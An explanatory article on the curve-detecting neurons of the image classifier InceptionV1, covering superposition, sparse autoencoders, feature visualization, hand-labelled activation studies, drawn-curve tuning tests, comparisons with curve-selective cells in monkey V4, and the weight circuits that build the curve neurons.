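# Curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the orientations that sparse autoencoders recover

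## InceptionV1, features and superposition

InceptionV1 is a neural network that classifies photographs by assigning a probability to each of 1,000 categories. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented it under the name GoogLeNet. It won that year's ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest that supplied about 1.2 million labelled training photographs. The winning entry averaged seven networks and left the right category out of its top five guesses on 6.67% of images. A single network, processing each image once, did so on 10.07%. Later classifiers are more accurate, but InceptionV1 still matters in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because a group of researchers set out to understand it neuron by neuron. They came to know best a family of about ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges, each at a different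 orientation.

### Positions, channels and branches

Most of the network's computation is convolution. A convolution uses a filter, a small grid of numbers called weights, which are learned in training. The network lays the filter over a patch of its input, multiplies each input value by the matching weight, and adds up the products along with a constant, the bias. It then applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which turns negative results into zero. The network repeats this calculation with the same weights across the input. A filter whose weights match a horizontal edge therefore produces a map of where the horizontal edges are.

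Each layer runs many filters over the same input, and the output of one filter is a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. In mixed3b, the cube measures 28 by 28 by 480. Each of its 784 positions has a column of 480 numbers, one per channel, which is the activation vector for that position. Because the filters are the same at every position, each channel's number measures the same thing in every column. Researchers can therefore pool vectors from many positions and images and treat them as points in a single 480-dimensional space, the layer's activation space.

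*Feature Visualization* uses "neuron" to mean one channel at one position, but work on the early layers of InceptionV1 mostly uses it to mean the whole channel. In that second sense, mixed3b has 480 neurons. The first five convolutional layers, called early vision, together have 1,056, about a tenth of the network's total.

| Layer | Filter sizes | Grid of positions | Neurons | Typical stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
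| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 | edges at an exact offset, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 | edges at a looser range of offsets |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 | lines, corners, very small curves |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 28×28 | 256 | early curves, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 28×28 | 480 | larger curves, spirals, object boundaries |

The two mixed layers consist of parallel branches that run filters of different sizes over the same input and join the results end to end. Szegedy and colleagues chose this design so that the network could process an image at several scales at once. In mixed3b the 1×1 branch supplies 128 channels, the 3×3 branch 192 and the 5×5 branch 96. The remaining 64 come from a branch that first takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

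Large filters require a lot of computation, so the 5×5 branch first reduces the 256 channels from mixed3a to 32, using a 1×1 convolution with its own ReLU. This step cuts the number of weights needed for the branch's 96 filters from about 614,000 (5 × 5 × 256 × 96) to about 85,000, including the 1×1 convolution. All input from mixed3a to these 96 neurons therefore passes through 32 numbers at each position. Most of the curve neurons are in this branch, as *Branch Specialization* (2021) documented.

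### The circuits program

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) launched the circuits program, an effort to understand InceptionV1. The group, then at OpenAI, compared its approach to early microscopy. While most interpretability research sought simple explanations of a whole network's behavior, the group proposed spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and the weights between them.

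The group framed the program with three claims, all of which it called speculative. The first was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which are subgraphs of the network that people can read as algorithms. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

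The group had stronger evidence for circuits than for universality. They could point to the weights that formed a circuit. In the later layer mixed4c, for instance, they found a neuron for cars whose weights favour wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Their evidence for universality was, as they acknowledged, only anecdotal. Curve neurons had turned up in three other image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet), but nobody had yet made a systematic comparison.

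A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, so in mixed3b it is a list of 480 weights. The dot product of an activation vector and a direction, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, measures how far the vector points along that direction. A single neuron is a direction with a weight of 1 for that neuron and 0 for the other 479.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that the ReLU may encourage features to align with individual neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately and so sets the neuron directions apart from all others. They call such a set of directions a privileged basis and stress that it encourages alignment but does not guarantee it.

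The term "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which excludes useful properties that nobody yet has a concept for. They preferred the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that this is slightly circular. In practice, researchers use the word for a property of the input that a network represents, and usually assume that the property corresponds to a direction.

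### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons in InceptionV1 do not correspond to one feature. The best-known example from Olah and colleagues is neuron 55 of layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the group generated images to excite the neuron, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each recognisable on its own, which suggests that the neuron does not detect some subtle property that all three share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons were a serious obstacle to the program because a single weight connecting two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations between meanings.

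The car neuron in mixed4c offers a clue to how polysemantic neurons arise. It responds cleanly to cars, but the next layer has no clean car neuron. Instead, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still distinguish which of them activated a shared neuron.

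Elhage and colleagues later generalized the term to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A 480-dimensional space has room for at most 480 directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature must have a nonzero dot product with at least one of them.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features and two neurons. The values of the two neurons are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and they can be negative, as they would be before a ReLU. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An input with several features present produces the sum of their arrows, each scaled by the strength of its feature. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's arrow and applies a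 ReLU.

Any two of the arrows have a dot product of −0.5, so when only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the raw readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two unwanted values are interference, the effect of one feature on the readings of others. The ReLU removes them here, so the readout is exact, but when several features are present the readout is wrong.

| Strengths of the three features | Values of the two neurons | Readings after the ReLU |
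|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.35 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two equally strong features are present, each halves the other's reading, and a weak feature's reading drops to zero when a strong one is also present. When all three are present in equal measure, the arrows cancel, and no readout could distinguish that input from one with no features. The arrangement therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained on rarely active features learn geometric arrangements like this one.

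Both neurons in the example respond to more than one feature, so superposition makes neurons polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron does not necessarily mean there is superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features lie on the two neuron axes and both arrows are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the arrows are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere.

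Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found another cause of polysemanticity while trying to build language models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. They argue that a neuron can improve the model's predictions more by representing two features ambiguously than by representing one and ignoring the other. In their example, with one neuron and four mutually exclusive features, representing two features instead of one lowers the training loss from about 0.8 to 0.7. A polysemantic neuron is therefore a good reason to suspect superposition, but determining whether it is present requires knowing the features' directions.

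### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model the directions are there to inspect. In a trained network somebody has to estimate them, and the sparse autoencoder is a common tool for the job. It is a small separate network that trains on activation vectors from the network under study. Two groups developed the method for language models at about the same time, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum:

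x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction in activation space, and these directions make up the dictionary. The number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly direction i is present in x. The dictionary and the vector b are the same for every input. Since superposition implies more features than neurons, the dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons mainly with a dictionary of 4,096 entries, and tried sizes up to 131,072.

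The part of the autoencoder that computes the strengths is the encoder:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights and cᵢ is a learned constant. The ReLU sets fᵢ(x) to zero when the sum is negative, so a direction can be entirely absent from an input. Bricken and colleagues chose not to use stronger algorithms for finding sparse combinations, because such an algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot extract from its activations. This encoder has about the same power as one of the network's own layers.

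Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make a loss as small as possible. Writing x̂ for the reconstruction on the right-hand side of the first equation, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

averaged over many activation vectors. The squared error keeps the reconstruction faithful. The other term is the L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength in use and so pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between them: a larger λ buys a sparser description at the cost of a worse reconstruction.

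The three arrows in the plane show why squared error is not enough. The vector (−0.5, 0.87) is the second arrow at strength 1. Because the three arrows add up to zero, it is also the sum of all three at strengths 1, 2 and 1. Both descriptions have a squared error of zero, but the penalty is 1λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so the first, which uses a single feature, has the lower loss.

The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features, an error known as shrinkage. If a single feature of true strength t is present and its direction has length 1, the loss is smallest at a strength of t − λ/2. The autoencoder could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening every dᵢ and shrinking every fᵢ(x) to match. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead multiplies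 each fᵢ(x) in the penalty by the length of dᵢ, so this rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so the number of entries does not show how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can also split one feature into several entries. They cite a 2026 result in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Researchers therefore need to check a learned direction against something known independently about the network.

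The early layers of InceptionV1 are unusually good for that kind of check, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on all five of them. The curve neurons had been the showpiece of the circuits program. *Curve Detectors*, the article devoted to them, describes ten neurons in mixed3b that collectively span all orientations, but it treats the single neuron as the unit throughout. If neurons are the wrong unit, the studies of curve neurons may have missed some curve features.

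## What the curve neurons in mixed3b respond to

*Curve Detectors*, which Nick Cammarata and colleagues from the circuits program published in 2020, grew out of a disagreement among interpretability researchers. Some took it almost for granted that single neurons can track recognisable properties of an image. Others suspected that supposed eye or car neurons really respond to a texture, or to something else that tends to accompany eyes and cars. Curves looked like a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than the edges that both sides agree a network's first layer detects. Anyone can also draw them in unlimited numbers, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels. The group expected to spend a week on the ten neurons in mixed3b, but the work took months.

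People who argue over whether a neuron "detects curves" may mean different things, and the group separated four claims. Causality means that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to appear with curves. Generality means that the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. Purity means that the neuron has no meaningful second function, so it is not polysemantic. Family means that the ten neurons together cover every orientation a curve can have. These orientations span the full 360 degrees because a curve has an inside and an outside, unlike a straight line, which looks the same after half a turn.

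### Images made to excite a neuron

Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a chosen neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, it always produced images of curves. The two sides of each curve had bright colours of opposite hue, which suggests that the neurons respond slightly more strongly when the colour changes at the boundary. Short lines also ran perpendicular to the curve. A second version of the procedure added a term that rewards variety among the images. With this term, a polysemantic neuron should produce images of its different meanings, as the cat-and-car neuron in mixed4e does, but the curve neurons still produced only curves.

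Olah and colleagues base their claim of causality on this experiment. A photograph of a clock contains hands and numerals as well as a curve, and any of these might excite the neuron, whereas an optimized image contains only what the procedure added to raise the activation.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, gave reasons to be wary of such inferences. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from optimized images and sends the two down different paths. A unit in the last layer still responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization showed a donut. Altering every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

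A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant here because it used an unaltered network, and nobody tampered with the curve neurons. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations produced by photographs of a class with those produced by a feature visualization of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as activations from photographs of different classes. This is a poor result for feature visualization, but the experiment tested only units in the last layer, whose visualizations depend on the whole network. It doesn't establish how reliable the method is for neurons as early as mixed3b.

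An optimized image shows, at best, where a neuron's response reaches its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, at any depth, knowing a unit's maximum and minimum responses guarantees nothing about its response to any other image. For any rule that predicts responses from these two extremes, there is a unit with the same extremes on which the rule is wrong by at least half the unit's range, and always guessing the midpoint would never do worse than that. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and only together with samples from the dataset.

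Cammarata and colleagues also acknowledged that a neuron might behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activation, or respond weakly to a second class of stimulus that optimization never produces. Feature visualization alone is therefore little evidence that a neuron responds only to curves, so they went on to look at photographs.

### One neuron on photographs

Some of this work required labelling by hand, so the group focused on one neuron, 3b:379, and assumed the rest of the family behaves the same way. Before the ReLU, the neuron's value averages about −200 across the dataset, and it rises above zero, causing the neuron to fire, in only 11% of cases. The frequency of activations falls exponentially as their strength increases.

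Values below zero are also informative, because they show how close the neuron came to firing. The group sampled random image patches at every level and found a regular progression.

| Value of 3b:379 before the ReLU | Typical image patches |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | curves much like the one in the neuron's feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | curves that are too flat, off in orientation or otherwise flawed |
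| Near zero | straight lines, patches without arcs, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | curves more than 45 degrees off |

Sampling images at every activation level avoids a known problem, which is that the strongest examples make a neuron look simpler than it is. Gorton (2024) also did this, sampling images from ten evenly spaced activation intervals.

Patches can still be misleading because the activation is a single number, which does not show what part of the patch produced it. Many of the patches that excite 3b:379 most, for example, are pictures of clocks. To find the part of the clock responsible, the group used attribution, which divides a neuron's activation among its inputs. A 5×5 filter over the 256 channels of mixed3a has 6,400 inputs. Each input's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight, and the sum of the contributions and the bias is the neuron's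 value before the ReLU. The group took the absolute value of each contribution so that inputs that lower the neuron's value would show up as well. They then generated an image that excites the mixed3a neurons in those proportions. The image follows the curve of the clock's rim when laid over the clock.

The sum and the individual contributions are not quite exact, because the method ignores the extra ReLU in the step that narrows the 5×5 branch's input to 32 channels. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this omission. The error is unlikely to be large enough for a clock hand to be mistaken for a rim.

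### Labelling by hand, and the 55%

Cammarata next sorted more than 800 patches into four groups without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The sample contained a fixed number of patches from each band of 100 activation units. A "curve" had to run across most of the patch at roughly the neuron's orientation. An "imperfect curve" had at least one significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc. An "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees from the neuron's orientation, and an "unrelated" patch had no curve. When the group compared the labels with the activations, the four categories separated cleanly, with curves producing the highest activations.

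The study's lead author did all the labelling himself. Hiding the activations kept him from favouring the neuron, but without a second labeller we can't tell how far another person would have agreed with him, particularly about what counts as an imperfect curve. After hours of looking at curves, he also began to see afterimages, a familiar problem in vision research, and could not be sure whether a faint curve was really in the picture.

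Many patches excited 3b:379 although the researcher who inspected them had seen no curve. Attribution revealed subtle curves in a good number of these patches, and the researchers concluded that in such cases the neuron detects curves better than a person does. That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the attribution image is made up of the stimuli that most excite mixed3a neurons. Many of those neurons respond to lines and small curves, so a faint hint of an arc can appear as a sharp one.

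The labelled sample contained as many strong activations as weak ones, but strong activations are very rare in the dataset. When the group weighted the labels by how often each activation level occurs, most of the patches labelled as curves were ones where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The neuron therefore appears to miss most curves, but even a few labelling mistakes could produce this result. Suppose that strong activations occur in one patch in a thousand, and that the labeller wrongly sees a curve in one of every hundred patches that leave the neuron silent. With 89% of patches silent, the mistakes would outnumber the strong activations almost nine to one. For this reason the group did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of how many of a detector's detections are correct and how many of the true cases it finds.

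The researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's expected value. An activation x that occurs with frequency p(x) contributes x · p(x), and the expected value is the sum of these contributions over all levels. Patches where the neuron doesn't fire contribute nothing, and a patch that activates it twice as strongly counts twice as much. With an exactly exponential tail, activations more than three times the average make up 5% of firings but 20% of the expected value. The researchers argued that this weighting approximates how much each level influences later layers. If anything, it undervalues strong activations, because some later steps pass on only the largest value in a neighbourhood.

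By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output. Olah and colleagues considered this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They did not measure how much each contributes. They conclude that any other stimulus that excites the curve neurons must be rare or excite them weakly. But weak activations are common, and a second function that contributes a little to many of them could account for a sizeable share of the total output.

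The labels alone cannot rule out a second function. The diverse feature visualizations are evidence against one nearly as strong as the first, and the attribution images are evidence against some weaker ones. The best evidence comes from the neurons' incoming weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign there of a second cause of firing, although they did not understand many of the smaller weights.

### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

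To test whether the ten curve neurons form a family, researchers took photographs that excite one of them, rotated the photographs, and recorded all ten neurons at each angle. Plotting every neuron's response against the rotation gives a joint tuning curve. Each neuron's response forms a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. As the image turns away from that orientation, the neuron's response fades and the next neuron's response rises. The neurons therefore respond to rotated versions of the same thing, even in real photographs with texture and clutter. The measurement does not rely on human judgement of what counts as a curve.

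Rotation is almost the only change one can make to a photograph without spoiling it. For finer control, the group wrote a program that draws curves of any orientation and radius, a technique they borrowed from experiments on animal vision. They showed the drawings to the network and plotted each neuron's response as a heatmap, with orientation on the horizontal axis and radius on the vertical.

These plain drawings excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. Such a value would be practically impossible under a normal distribution, but the curve neurons' activations have a much heavier tail. If a neuron fires on 11% of patches and its activations follow an exact exponential, a response of 24 standard deviations should occur in roughly two patches per million. Photographs could therefore produce responses this strong, but only rarely.

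Each neuron responded most strongly to drawings that matched its feature visualization in orientation and curvature. These results also answer much of Geirhos and colleagues' objection to using feature visualizations as causal evidence. When changing only a drawing's orientation makes the neuron stop responding, the curve's orientation is the cause, and this conclusion doesn't depend on an optimized image.

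On the heatmap, the region where a neuron responds is triangular, wide where the curves are tight and narrow where they are almost straight. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians. The neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, according to Olah and colleagues, and at that radius an arc 60 pixels long turns through 57 degrees. At a radius of 30 pixels the same length turns through 115 degrees, and at 180 pixels through only 19. A tight arc therefore contains many orientations, and a full circle contains all of them, so some part of a tight arc will activate the neuron over a wide range of rotations.

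At the narrow end of the triangle, a straight edge in the right orientation still excites the neuron somewhat. To test whether the neuron accepts any shape whose parts run in the right direction, the group used drawn angles, each made of two straight lines meeting at a corner. The heatmap showed two thin streaks instead of a triangle. Each streak marks the rotations at which one side of the angle lies along the tangent of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the streaks met, at the angle that most resembles the curve. The group then rounded off the corner in stages. Each rounder shape excited the neuron more than the one before, and the space between the streaks filled in until the triangle returned. The neuron therefore responds somewhat to a line or a corner and most strongly to a smooth arc. The group could not test every possible shape, and chose angles because it considered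 them the most likely to excite the neuron without being curves.

Filling in the shapes and changing their colours made little difference to the neurons' responses, as it should if the neurons detect curves in general. A small exception is that the neurons mildly prefer different colours on the two sides of the boundary.

A more serious problem is that the neurons' responses are fragile. The heatmaps contain thin wisps where a change in orientation or radius that a person would barely notice alters the response by several standard deviations. The drawings varied only in orientation and radius, and the group suspected that there are worse cases in the far larger space of all possible pixel changes. Similar fragility appears as early as conv2d1, the second layer. The neurons thus tolerate a wide range of curves overall, but their responses are uneven enough that the response to any single drawing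 deserves little weight.

Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves in 2024, after correcting small errors in a widely used copy of InceptionV1 that had noticeably changed the network's behaviour. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, repeated it in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). Both times, individual neurons again responded to limited ranges of orientation.

### Reading a radial tuning curve

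Heatmaps take up a lot of room, and ten of them are hard to compare side by side. Cammarata therefore suggested bending the orientation axis into a circle. In this radial tuning curve, the direction from the centre gives the orientation of the drawn curve, and the distance from the centre gives the neuron's activation in standard deviations. The plot has one petal for each orientation the neuron prefers. Each petal points towards its orientation, its length shows how strongly the neuron responds, and its width shows how far the curve can rotate before the response fades.

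When the whole family is plotted on one chart, overlapping petals mean that neighbouring neurons share the orientations between them, and an empty sector means that no neuron in the family responds strongly to those orientations. The neurons in mixed3b have clean single petals, without the faint second petal on the opposite side that some curve neurons in earlier layers have. But the chart has empty sectors, two of them large, so the claim that the family covers every orientation holds only approximately, even on the group's own evidence.

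The chart shows only orientation. A neuron that responded to both curves and fur would look as clean on it as one that responded only to curves, so the chart is relevant to the claim that these neurons form a family but hardly to whether each one responds only to curves.

### Combing

The feature visualizations show short lines at right angles to the curve. These are not just an artifact of optimization, because the neurons respond slightly more strongly when small lines run into the curve from either side, like the teeth of a comb. The group called this combing. It also occurs in neurons for straight lines and in curve neurons from other models, including models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. When the group tried to use attribution to trace curves in photographs, combing added unwanted spurs to the traced outlines.

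Nobody knows why curve neurons also respond to lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect called combing. It may arise because many curves in the modern world have lines running up to them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might also help the network use curve neurons to detect fur. Or perpendicular lines may provide more contrast with the curve than a plain background does, which would fit with the fact that curves in opposing orientations suppress the neuron.

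Finally, the group suggests that combing is only a by-product of how the network builds curve neurons. A curve neuron has to distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture of parallel lines, and it seems to do this partly by responding less when other lines run alongside the curve. Perpendicular lines already suppress edge neurons in an earlier layer. Responding to perpendicular lines may be an easy way to limit such inhibition without using extra neurons.

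If either of the first two explanations is right, combing is a minor second function that makes the neurons slightly less pure as curve detectors. If combing is a by-product, it does not count as a function.

### Other vision models

The group found curve neurons in every vision model they examined in detail. Olah and colleagues reported curve neurons in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. They also reported that some similar low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in models trained on Places365 and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. All of these models are convolutional networks and most were trained on ImageNet, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

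A vision transformer is a better test because it has a different architecture. It cuts the image into square patches and uses attention, a mechanism that lets each patch draw information from all the others. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of such a network and labelled thousands of the learned features by hand. Some of the second-layer features were for curves. Radial tuning curves showed that each of these features responded consistently at its own angle and that together they covered the circle.

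This is good evidence that vision models tend to represent curves by orientation, whatever their architecture. The directions came from an autoencoder, so they are not evidence that single neurons in these models represent curves this way. In the same study, people judged the autoencoder features more interpretable than the raw neurons in every layer.

### Curve-selective cells in monkeys

Neuroscientists had long known of cells with similar preferences in V4, an area of the monkey visual cortex. V4 is midway between V1, where cells respond to the orientation of short straight edges, and the inferotemporal cortex, where they respond to complex shapes. Pasupathy (2006) describes experiments in which monkeys viewed isolated angles and curves. Their V4 cells responded according to how sharp the shape was and which way it pointed, much as the curve neurons respond to drawn curves.

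The resemblance to V4 cells is looser for complete outlines. Pasupathy and Connor (2001) tested V4 cells with 366 closed shapes assembled from convex and concave pieces. Each cell responded to many different shapes, but the shapes that most excited it usually shared one kind of boundary at one position, such as a concave stretch on the right. The cell's response therefore depends on where the curve lies on the object. The tests on InceptionV1 measured only how a curve is oriented and how tightly it bends.

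The review *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* reports that V4 cells prefer segments of curved contour in natural images as well as in drawn shapes, while V1 cells prefer straight contours in the same natural images. The V4 preference for curves therefore comes from the cells rather than from the choice of pictures. Critics could also attribute the curve selectivity in the InceptionV1 experiments to the drawings used there.

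The primate visual area V4 has a counterpart to this family of curve neurons. Tang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, recorded activity across the surface of V4 and found patches less than a millimetre wide whose cells prefer curved contours to straight ones. Within these patches, cells that prefer particular curve orientations cluster together. The grouping is loose, since neighbouring cells also differed a good deal in the other shapes they preferred.

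Researchers have also applied feature visualization to neurons in monkeys. In *The DeepTune framework*, Abbasi-Asl, Chen and colleagues (2018) generated preferred images for 71 V4 cells and found several types of curvature preference among them. Cammarata and colleagues point to another such experiment, in which one of the images that most excited a V4 cell was a circular shape with lines sticking out of it. The image resembles combing, but they call this weak evidence, and it comes from a single cell.

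Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, made the most direct comparison by testing AlexNet's units as if they were cells in a monkey. They showed the network 362 shapes from the V4 experiments and fitted each unit's responses with a model that neuroscientists use for V4. The model multiplies two bell-shaped curves, one for how sharply the boundary bends and one for the position of the bend around the shape's centre. The best units fitted the model about as well as the best of 109 V4 cells did. Training mattered a great deal, since in a copy of the network with random weights only about 14% of units had a correlation with the model above 0.5, and none came near the top of the range.

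Their results also show that drawn stimuli can mislead. One unit in AlexNet's second layer fitted the model very well and appeared to prefer a sharp point at the upper left. On photographs, it responded to lines at one orientation, and it had responded to the pointed shapes only because they contain long edges at that orientation. Its preferences also changed when the shapes moved a few pixels to the side. V4 cells' preferences are much more stable under such shifts, and only the last four layers of AlexNet typically matched or approached that stability.

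## How the network builds its curve neurons

A neuron's responses to test images can mislead researchers, as the AlexNet unit's did. In an artificial network, researchers can also read the weights that produce those responses. This is feasible for the curve neurons because they are in mixed3b, which is only the fifth layer. In outline, the network builds lines and small curves from edges, then larger curves from those.

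### From edges to early curves

Many neurons in conv2d0, the first layer, are Gabor filters. The weights of a Gabor filter form a few parallel stripes, alternately positive and negative, that fade towards the rim of the filter. An edge parallel to the stripes produces a large positive sum when its bright side falls on positive weights. If the edge moves by the width of one stripe, its bright side falls on negative weights, the sum turns negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Gabor filters in InceptionV1 and other vision models almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, so one fires where the other outputs zero.

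The next layer, conv2d1, uses 1×1 filters, so a single weight links each of its neurons to each channel of conv2d0. Its complex Gabor neurons have positive weights to several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including both members of a pair. If s is the sum that one member computes before its ReLU, the pair together contributes

ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|

which is the same whichever side of the edge is darker. This still falls to zero at positions where s itself is zero, so the neuron also needs pairs with other offsets. In an idealised case with two pairs a quarter of a cycle apart, the total response to a striped pattern is |cos φ| + |sin φ|, where φ is the position of the stripes. That total varies only between 1 and 1.41. A complex Gabor neuron therefore depends on the angle of an edge but hardly on its exact position or the direction of its contrast. The name comes from the complex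 cells of the visual cortex, which behave similarly.

The 3×3 filters of conv2d2 can combine edges from neighbouring positions. About a quarter of the neurons in this layer respond to a single longer line, and others respond to tiny curves made of short edges at gradually changing angles. The circuits group distinguished two types of curve neuron here. Concentric curve neurons respond most to several small nested arcs with the same orientation but increasing radii. The group believed these neurons help later curve neurons respond to a wide range of radii. Combed edge neurons respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. They also respond to curves and contribute to the combing of later curve neurons.

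Ordinary curve neurons first appear in mixed3a. They resemble those in mixed3b, except that their radial tuning curves have a weak second petal about 180 degrees from the main one. The group called these second petals echoes, and the curve neurons in conv2d2 have them too.

The echoes may have a geometric cause. An arc and its half-turned copy can share a tangent at their midpoints and differ only in which way they bend away from it. A neuron in conv2d2 covers a patch of the image 19 pixels wide. Over that width, a curve with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by less than one pixel, so the two arcs are almost identical. The early curve neurons in mixed3a cover about 43 pixels, over which the curve departs by 4 pixels. Through these early neurons, a curve neuron in mixed3b covers about 75 pixels, over which the curve departs by 13 pixels, making the two arcs easy to distinguish.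 Fel and colleagues instead interpret neurons that repeat at 180 degrees as picking up one Fourier component of a continuous representation.

### Excitation along the arc

Besides a wider view, a curve neuron needs weights that separate its preferred arc from everything else in the patch. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined how the early curve neurons of mixed3a connect to those of mixed3b. A 5×5 grid of weights links each early neuron to each later one, with one weight for each relative position.

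When an early curve neuron and a later one have similar preferred orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace the arc that the later neuron detects, and the weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative. A piece of curve tangent to the arc at any point therefore raises the later neuron's value. When the early neuron has the opposing orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. Early curve and line neurons together make up most of the circuit.

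The grids also reflect how the tangent turns along the arc. Neighbouring positions in mixed3a are 8 pixels apart, so a 5×5 grid spans 32 pixels between its outermost centres. Over that distance, the tangent of an arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns through about 31 degrees, so the orientation at each end differs from the middle's by about 15 degrees. An early neuron with an orientation slightly different from the middle's should fit one end better than the other. Olah and colleagues often found stronger positive weights on the side where the early neuron fits better.

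This pattern of weights explains much of the curve neurons' behavior. A straight line excites the neuron only a little because it is tangent to the arc only near one point, while a smooth arc excites it through positive weights along the arc's whole length. An opposing curve inhibits the neuron through negative weights, which fits the strongly negative values 3b:379 showed for curves more than 45 degrees off. The inhibition should also remove the echoes. An opposing curve weakly excites the early neurons of the preferred orientation, but it strongly excites those of its own orientation, and the negative weights from those neurons can outweigh the echo.

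The network does not contain these grids as such. Because the 5×5 branch first narrows its input to 32 channels, researchers calculate each grid from two sets of weights:

W(a → b, Δ) = Σₖ u(a, k) v(k, b, Δ)

Here a is a channel of mixed3a, b is a curve neuron and Δ is a relative position. The weight u(a, k) links a to the narrow channel k, v(k, b, Δ) links k to b, and the sum runs over all 32 narrow channels. Like attribution, the sum ignores the ReLU between the two steps, so a grid is accurate only when the input keeps the narrow channels it depends on above zero.

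The account also leaves out many smaller weights. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies the choice of connections in such diagrams. They scored every grid of weights leading to a neuron, removed those with low scores without retraining, and measured how closely the neuron's responses to 2,000 photographs still matched the originals. For one neuron in AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 grids were enough to give responses highly correlated with the originals.

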